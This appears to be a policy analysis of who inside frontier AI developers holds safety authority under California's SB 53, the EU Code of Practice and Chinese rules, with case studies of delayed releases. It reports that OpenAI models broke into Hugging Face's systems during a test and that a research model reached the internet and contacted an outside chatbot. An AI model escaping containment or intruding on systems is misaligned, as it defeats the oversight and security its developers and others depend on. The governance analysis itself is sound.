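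A rule requiring every developer to create a safety officer with a veto would be much easier to challenge. Developers could argue that it adds a new duty instead of implementing an existing one, and that legislators removed a milder version of the same duty in March 2026. The department has a precedent in its cybersecurity rules, which require financial companies to designate a chief information security officer, but those rules rest on its powers over the financial industry.

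California's agencies have narrower powers. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, can issue rules recognising equivalent federal reporting standards. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model". Neither has a general power to add duties, so California would almost certainly need a new law to make a safety officer compulsory.

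### Early tests of enforcement

An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to read a company's own framework. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to a February report in Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

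OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it had tried to clarify the wording by describing a narrower set of cases in which the safeguards were necessary. A company that can explain an unclear rule at release is likely to explain it in its own favour. If the framework named the person who interprets it and required a written reason beforehand, the attorney general would at least have a decision to examine.

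In the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called this a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm.

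A company's duty to follow its own framework is broader than its duty to report incidents. Frameworks must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. A company that breaks its own rules during an internal test could therefore be liable even if it doesn't have to report the resulting incident.

On November 15, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office's case summary does not mention SB 53. California can also pursue misleading business conduct under general consumer protection law, so a win for the state would not necessarily settle how courts will read a safety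 framework. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta's office has been "beefing up" its AI expertise.

Prosecutors can pursue an individual without a law that requires a named officer. The Florida Attorney General is suing to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive. The case relies on Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices and on common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The chief executive is the obvious person to sue when outsiders don't know who else took part in a decision. A law requiring companies to name a responsible officer might help identify someone closer to the facts, but it could also let a chief executive shift blame to that officer.

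### Federal proposals

The federal government may weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state laws on AI development. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act without governance duties could remove even the requirement to describe who reviews a model.

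*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. None of the five requires companies to name a responsible officer, although Amodei's own company is the best known for having one.

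This may make sense because Amodei's plan would limit what anyone inside a company could approve. It would give the government power to block risky training, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access could also see how a decision was made, and might notice if the person with the title had no real say. But somebody at the company would still have to decide whether to ask for permission, what evidence to show the evaluators and whether to stop before the government ordered it, and the five principles don't specify who.

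### The person in charge in China

China regulates many public AI services through algorithm filing. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, make the service provider responsible for algorithm security. Article 7 requires the provider to have systems for reviewing algorithms, monitoring security and responding to incidents, and to employ enough specialists for the size of the service. The article does not mention an individual in charge.

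Under Article 24, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details within ten working days of launch. These include the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment, but the article does not list an individual's name. In its online filing form, however, the government asks the company to identify a person responsible for algorithm security. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI extend the filing duty to chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion.

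China's Cybersecurity Law is clearer about naming a person, as it requires network operators to designate someone in charge of cybersecurity. That person must see that the company protects its networks and data. A responsible scaling officer also deals with other risks, such as a model giving a user instructions for making a weapon, which could happen even if the model were secure against hackers.

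The 2022 provisions do not give the person named on the filing form any power to block a release. Their penalties fall on the provider, which can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for failing to file or to meet the duties in Article 7. The Cybersecurity Law, however, allows fines on the managers directly responsible for a violation. A Chinese security manager can therefore face a personal penalty that SB 53 does not impose on an American safety officer, but does not necessarily have more power to prevent the violation.

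## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

The European Union goes further than California or New York in describing who inside a company should handle severe risks, but its code is voluntary. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, calls for developers to divide responsibility for systemic risk among directors, executives, operational teams and auditors. It does not call for them to name these people publicly or to give any of them the power to stop a release.

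### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

The legal duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 does not mention a responsible officer or committee.

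The Code's safety chapter offers one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that developers that do not sign compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

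Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the AI Act, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the Act reserves its formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, which are technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal. A signatory that ignored the Code's rules on responsibility would not automatically break the Act, but it would lose its simplest evidence of compliance and need to find other evidence.

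In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The list does not show how many of the smaller companies committed to the safety chapter, which is optional for a developer without a systemic-risk model. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

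### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

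These powers took effect on time even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which the drafting chairs had recommended when the Code came out.

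The chairs had also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few staff, the office will probably rely heavily on companies' own accounts of who is responsible for what.

The Code's rules on responsibility appear not to have changed since 2025. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years and would invite signatories to sign any new version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how to interpret the existing text and gives companies a checklist. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because companies most need clarification there.

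### The four responsibilities

The rules are in Commitment 8, which has three measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Measure 8.1 asks signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk clearly at all levels of the company, including these four:

1. Oversight: supervising the way the company assesses and reduces systemic risks.
2. Ownership: managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
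3. Support and monitoring: helping the company to manage the risks and checking how well it does so.
4. Assurance: giving the board, or another suitable independent body, grounds for confidence that the company's risk processes are adequate.

Companies divide this work among five levels: the board or another independent body, the top executives, the operational teams, any internal auditors and any external auditors. The scheme closely follows the three lines model, with the board overseeing all three lines.

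Suppose tests show that a new model is unexpectedly good at helping people make a virus more dangerous. The head of research, who is responsible for managing the risk, must have the model fixed or hold it back. A chief risk officer checks the test results and whether the fix worked. An internal auditor examines whether the company's testing can be trusted, and reports to a board committee that can question everyone involved.

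Ownership also matters after something has gone wrong. Signatories promise to report a serious cyberattack involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role. 高 reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If Benifei was right, nobody managing OpenAI's response had told the regulator before the company told the public, though OpenAI may still have met the five-day deadline.

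### The arrangement that counts as compliance

Measure 8.1 lets each signatory divide the four responsibilities to suit its structure. It also describes one arrangement in detail. A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. This presumption applies to Measure 8.1, not to the AI Act.

Under the listed arrangement:

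- A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, has oversight. One or more suitable independent bodies can do this instead.
- The executives who run the activities that create systemic risk, such as the heads of research and product, own that risk. They assign narrower duties to the managers below them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create systemic risk.
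- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance, with the help of an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

For small companies, the Code lets one director take on most of the oversight and waives the rule separating the monitoring executive from research and product work.

The separation rule is the strictest part of the arrangement for a large developer. An executive who both runs and monitors a research programme is checking their own work, and any delay they recommend will hold up their own projects. The rule applies only to the monitoring executive. Under the Code, the heads of research and product are expected to take responsibility for the risks they create, so they are not excluded from safety decisions.

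A signatory can reject the separation rule and still fulfil Measure 8.1, but it then cannot rely on the presumption. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its own division of responsibilities is clear and suits the company.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 aims to give officers the means to do their jobs. Signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the staff, money, information, computing power and other resources given to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1.

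Computing power can be the hardest of the four resources for a safety team to get, because serious tests of a large model need the same chips that researchers want for training the next one. A safety executive without a guaranteed share may have to ask the head of research for chips. The Code sets no minimum and requires only that resources be "appropriate" for the risks, so safety executives may still have to argue for what they need, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already does.

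Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk. In the Code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and those who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives to judge them without bias. The company also tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information in the reasonable belief that it is true.

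These are examples, so a signatory has not strictly promised any one of them, but they suggest what the AI Office could ask for. One is an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey would be useful evidence at OpenAI, given the dispute over its three dismissed safety researchers.

### Where Anthropic's roles would fit

Anthropic has published information about its governance for longer than most signatories. When it announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it described the frameworks the Code requires as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic designed its roles for that policy, and they fit some of the Code's four responsibilities better than others.

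The table is an analysis of public documents. It does not show that Anthropic has broken the Code, because a company can fulfil Measure 8.1 without adopting the listed arrangement.

| Responsibility | Closest match at Anthropic | Does it fit the listed arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably, if a board committee has the job or the trust counts as a suitable independent body |
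| Ownership | The chief executive, and the chief science officer for research | Yes |
| Support and monitoring | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Doubtful if the officer also runs research |
| Assurance | Colleagues who criticise draft Risk Reports, and outside reviewers | Partly; it depends on whether an internal auditor also covers this work |

The financially disinterested trust may be better suited to oversight than the full board, which includes the chief executive. But the trust mainly elects directors, so it is an odd choice to supervise risk management from month to month. The board could resolve this by assigning oversight to a committee.

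Anthropic's arrangements also match the assurance requirement only loosely. The board receives colleagues' criticisms, which is valuable, but criticising one report is a smaller job than judging whether the whole system works. The roughly annual outside review of Anthropic's procedures comes closer. Outsiders can't tell from either one who is responsible for giving the board an overall opinion.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the hardest role to classify. Overseeing how the company carries out its policy and handling reports of breaches both look like monitoring, but approving models looks more like ownership. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 announcement of Jared Kaplan's appointment, identifies him as chief science officer. An executive responsible for the company's research could not be the monitoring executive under the listed arrangement.

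This assessment could change if Kaplan no longer holds the post, or if he advises on science without being responsible for the teams that build the models. The policy was still Version 3.4, which names no one, when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. Kaplan's title of chief science officer suggests that he is responsible for those teams but does not prove it.

Anthropic may also have given the monitoring job to someone else. The Code requires "at least one" suitable executive, so one other person without research or product duties would be enough. Anthropic would likely record this in its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for California's law and other regulation. The company's July 2026 summary of that framework describes the risks covered, the thresholds, the safeguards and incident response, but not who monitors risk management.

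If nobody else is responsible for monitoring, Anthropic could defend its arrangement as a suitable alternative because the officer cannot approve a Risk Report alone, the trust can ask for an outside review, and organisations such as METR publish their criticisms. The argument is reasonable, but most of these checks apply to a particular report, often after the decision. Monitoring under the Code is continuous and includes carrying out risk assessments.

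The Commission's October report could make such a defence harder. It interprets Measure 8.1 partly by its purpose and by the EU legal principle that a rule should be read so that it is effective in practice. On that approach, the AI Office would probably want to know who at Anthropic can judge the research programme without being responsible for its progress.

Anthropic could fix the mismatch fairly easily. Kaplan could remain Responsible Scaling Officer and count as an owner of the risk, while an executive with no research or product duties took over the monitoring. The joint decision on Risk Reports would not have to change.

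OpenAI faces a similar question now that it has merged its safety and research teams. Its head of safety reports to a vice president of research and safety, who would not qualify as the monitoring executive. OpenAI could give the monitoring role to an executive outside research, such as its chief compliance officer, but that person would need enough technical staff to assess the models.

### What companies disclose

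Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility, and must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary, which for OpenAI is its Frontier Governance Framework. That document assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland but does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities, which are owning the risks, monitoring them and providing assurance.

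Giving oversight to the Irish directors makes legal sense because their company is the official provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. If a model still in training in the United States were dangerous, the directors could presumably object to its release in Europe, but OpenAI does not explain whether they could do more.

OpenAI also promises regular legal and compliance reviews of its risk management, and an assessment of the framework at least once a year. If the assessment finds that OpenAI has not followed the Code, the company will draw up a plan to correct this. OpenAI does not say whether these reviews are part of the monitoring or the assurance.

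The AI Office should learn more from Model Reports, which signatories submit for each systemic-risk model. In each report, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must still send the reasons for its decision without delay.

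Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that these disclosures miss crucial evidence. Lena's objection is that developers choose what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. This is too strong on the meaning of "safe", because the Code requires a company to justify its criteria for acceptable risk. The objection is more convincing on the other two choices. A report can describe every test in detail without revealing that someone decided not to run another, or who made that decision.

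### What the Code leaves out

The Code does not require signatories to name the people responsible, either in public or in the framework they send to the AI Office. It describes roles, so a title such as "Head of Research" would be enough. The AI Office can ask for a name under its powers to request information, but outsiders would not necessarily learn the name or find out if that person left.

The Code also does not give any of the four roles a veto. The chief executive can release a model even if the monitoring executive finds it too dangerous and the auditor finds that the tests were poor.

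The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2 of the Code as requiring companies that sign it to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. This could help Anthropic's officer, who can usually no longer cite the Responsible Scaling Policy to block a high-risk model. The officer could instead object that Anthropic had promised the EU to go ahead only if the risk was acceptable. Anthropic still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

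The AI Act's fines on model providers also fall on the company, not on the executive who made the decision. The Commission can impose them for breaches of the Act, such as failing to assess and reduce systemic risks. At 3 percent of turnover, the maximum fine for a provider with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A fine that large gives directors a good reason to listen to whoever monitors the risks.

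## Have these roles delayed or changed a release?

AI companies have delayed, restricted or paused several models for safety reasons, mostly in 2026. In nearly every case, outsiders cannot tell whether a safety officer or committee caused the decision or whether the chief executive would have made it anyway. The best evidence that a safety body changed management's plans is Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had twice formally requested a delay.

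If a safety officer tried to hold back a model that the chief executive wanted to release, the outcome would better show which of them had more power. No such dispute between Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer appears to have become public since the company created the post in 2023.

### Anthropic's missed requirements in 2024

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. After a year under that policy, Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

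- It finished its most recent tests three days late.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to raise the alarm well before a model became dangerous.

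The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic said the extra time had produced better tests. The missing techniques matter more because testing without them can make a model look weaker than it is, and a determined attacker would use them. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

The company did not report delaying any model because of the shortfalls. It dealt with several of them by changing the rules. It extended the testing interval to six months and acknowledged in the new policy that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. It also began tracking gaps in its testing techniques.

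Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over and the company published the findings of its review. Anthropic wrote its account as "we", so outsiders cannot tell whether McCandlish discovered the shortfalls, approved them in advance, or learned of them from the review.

### Stronger safeguards in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards that it had never used before. Its policy required them for models that crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed that threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

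In October 2024, Anthropic had outlined a plan with four layers of protection against misuse. The company would control who could use a model with fewer restrictions, screen requests and answers as they happened, analyse suspicious conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way around the filters.

The chief executive and the officer had formal authority over the decision. Kaplan defended it in Time magazine, saying the company preferred caution when it could not rule out the risk. This is Anthropic's clearest case of a written rule changing the terms of a release. But Anthropic has not disclosed whether the safeguards delayed the launch or whether Kaplan had to persuade anyone.

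Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also relaxed the standard's requirements for protecting the model from theft. The requirements had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

Kaplan presumably supported this change, since the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy. Anthropic called it a minor revision, and a company should correct a promise it cannot keep. But Anthropic made the correction just before the promise first applied, so it is hard to argue that the security rule delayed the release.

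According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against misuse that it had not noticed. The gap was in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". If an officer approves a model because of a particular safeguard, someone needs to keep checking that the safeguard works.

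### The wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. These organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did not open general access to models of this class until June.

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem to have required the decision on Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and on April 2 it clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. The February Risk Report did not supply the reasoning for the decision, because it covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) therefore did not cover Mythos Preview.

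Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed credit for the delay of Mythos, although he and the responsible scaling officer would normally approve a deployment together. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange from October in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company's record. Amodei replied with a list of safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay, and acknowledged that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

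Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions on the list were costly and did not think any of them was a scheme. But he thought other legitimate considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. With Mythos, these might have included the cost of running the model or requests from governments and software companies for more time. No public information shows whether the officer recommended the delay, agreed to it or had little to do with it.

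### The dispute over the AI research threshold

The most detailed record of a contested safety judgment at Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The dispute is over one of the two ways to cross the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can either observe or expect the doubling for this condition to be met. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

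METR had already questioned how the company made this judgment. Reviewing the February Risk Report, METR noted that the case for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, although METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers from similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could fully automate it.

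That possibility became the main issue in the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt missing from the public version.

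METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speedup as about double, since the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold, but the company thought it might have crossed that threshold.

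In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the finding does not mean that Anthropic had hidden a dangerous model. They thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

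The chief executive and the officer, who approve each Risk Report, presumably knew about the doubts that the public version left out. Outsiders cannot tell which of them, if either, approved the public wording or considered wording closer to METR's suggestion.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data with METR, and let it interview researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

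The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. METR's main analysis found that this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the tasks were. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. Much of the earlier speedup probably had other causes.

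Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on the findings and the policy, that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The result is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find much acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

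This time the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, commented publicly, writing on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds as the company.

Brinsa, drawing on an Associated Press report, identifies McCandlish as the current responsible scaling officer, so Kaplan has apparently handed the post back to its first holder. Kaplan's title of chief science officer suggested that he ran the research he judged in that role. Whether McCandlish does the same depends on his other duties.

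### How Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold

Anthropic disclosed its change of view to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the registration document the company filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

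The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic published a safety report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

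Basing the judgment on expectations has an advantage, because benchmarks measure models that already exist, and by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But it gives outsiders even less to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material METR could not publish.

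Anthropic has not said who made the determination. McCandlish probably took part, because the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. The company's lawyers may have influenced the determination as much as its safety staff did, since investors can sue over a misleading registration document. The timing slightly supports this, because the company reached its new position during the final revisions before the share sale.

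Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any model, because whether the policy requires a delay also depends on what competitors have. Zinner lists other steps that Anthropic plans at this point, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for threats from staff or from the AI systems themselves. The company also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended.

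### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company needed time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

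Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the pause was to last until the filters against misuse improved, and that Anthropic had restricted internal use of one frontier model until it could do more tests. These steps affect a release more directly than delaying the start of training does.

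The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to work on safety and security, having already moved dozens. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making models more capable. The officer's duties include ensuring that safety work has enough resources, so the officer may have influenced the reallocation. But Amodei announced it, and neither Rojas nor Ortutay mentions the officer.

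Nothing public shows that the policy required the delay. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to demand a higher standard for the next generation of models, which suggests a new decision rather than an existing rule. He had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, so he would probably have wanted some delay no matter who the officer was. McCandlish may still have influenced the delay's length or conditions.

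*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is a post of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there doubted that the delay was real, asking whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage of work. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone inside would probably expose it. Rojas notes that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

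### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and disclosed that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The evidence was preliminary, so it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework strictly required a pause.

In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause led to a lasting change in how the company trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

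It is not clear who ordered either pause. The chief executive can stop the company's training runs without any special safety power, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend that he do so. The board committee oversees these decisions and might have pressed for a pause. The new vetoes for senior reviewers probably do not explain the September pause, since OpenAI published the guidelines containing them eight days after the pause began and was still putting them into practice.

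Under the emergency rule that OpenAI described in August, on-call staff had to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the rule applied in September, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, staff who had the authority to stop the run missed that limit by about two hours.

OpenAI held back another model in November. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in a post a few hours after Amodei's essay that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. Here too, top executives made the announcement. Each company also has less to lose from a delay if its closest rival is waiting.

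### The dismissed researchers

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak argued that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and said the company had objected to the manner of the communication.

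Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Five weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company, so it was evidently not opposed to all contact with METR. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff outside safety.

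The dismissals do not appear to have changed any release, and it is unclear who decided to fire the three. The case still matters to the board committee because it relies on staff to report dangers that management has not reported.

### Microsoft's test in India

The clearest public case of a company bypassing a safety body involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models such as GPT-4 before public release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before the board approved it.

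Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some small tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand. It said the board had approved them later.

The central claim is sound, though the episode looks smaller than a full launch from Microsoft's reply. The staff involved may have thought of it as an experiment that did not need approval. That possibility is a weakness in any rule about releases, since real users can encounter a model in a test just as they would after a launch. It is not publicly known who at Microsoft allowed the tests to begin, or whether that person faced any consequences.

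### Would the chief executive have acted anyway?

An outsider can credit a safety role with a delay only if there is some reason to think that management would otherwise have gone ahead. The committee's two requests at OpenAI are the closest to meeting this test, because the committee was outside management and management had to comply. Even then, executives might have delayed the models on their own if the committee had waited a few more days.

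The May 2025 safeguards are harder to classify. Anthropic's policy probably made a difference, whether or not Kaplan personally did. The company had told its staff and the public what it would do if it could not rule out the danger, so launching Opus 4 without strict filters would have meant openly breaking that commitment. Still, Amodei might have wanted those filters even without a policy.

The table gives a judgment on each case. "Formal decision" refers to the person or body that had the authority to decide under the company's rules at the time.

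| Case | Formal decision | Who visibly acted | Did a safety role change the outcome? |
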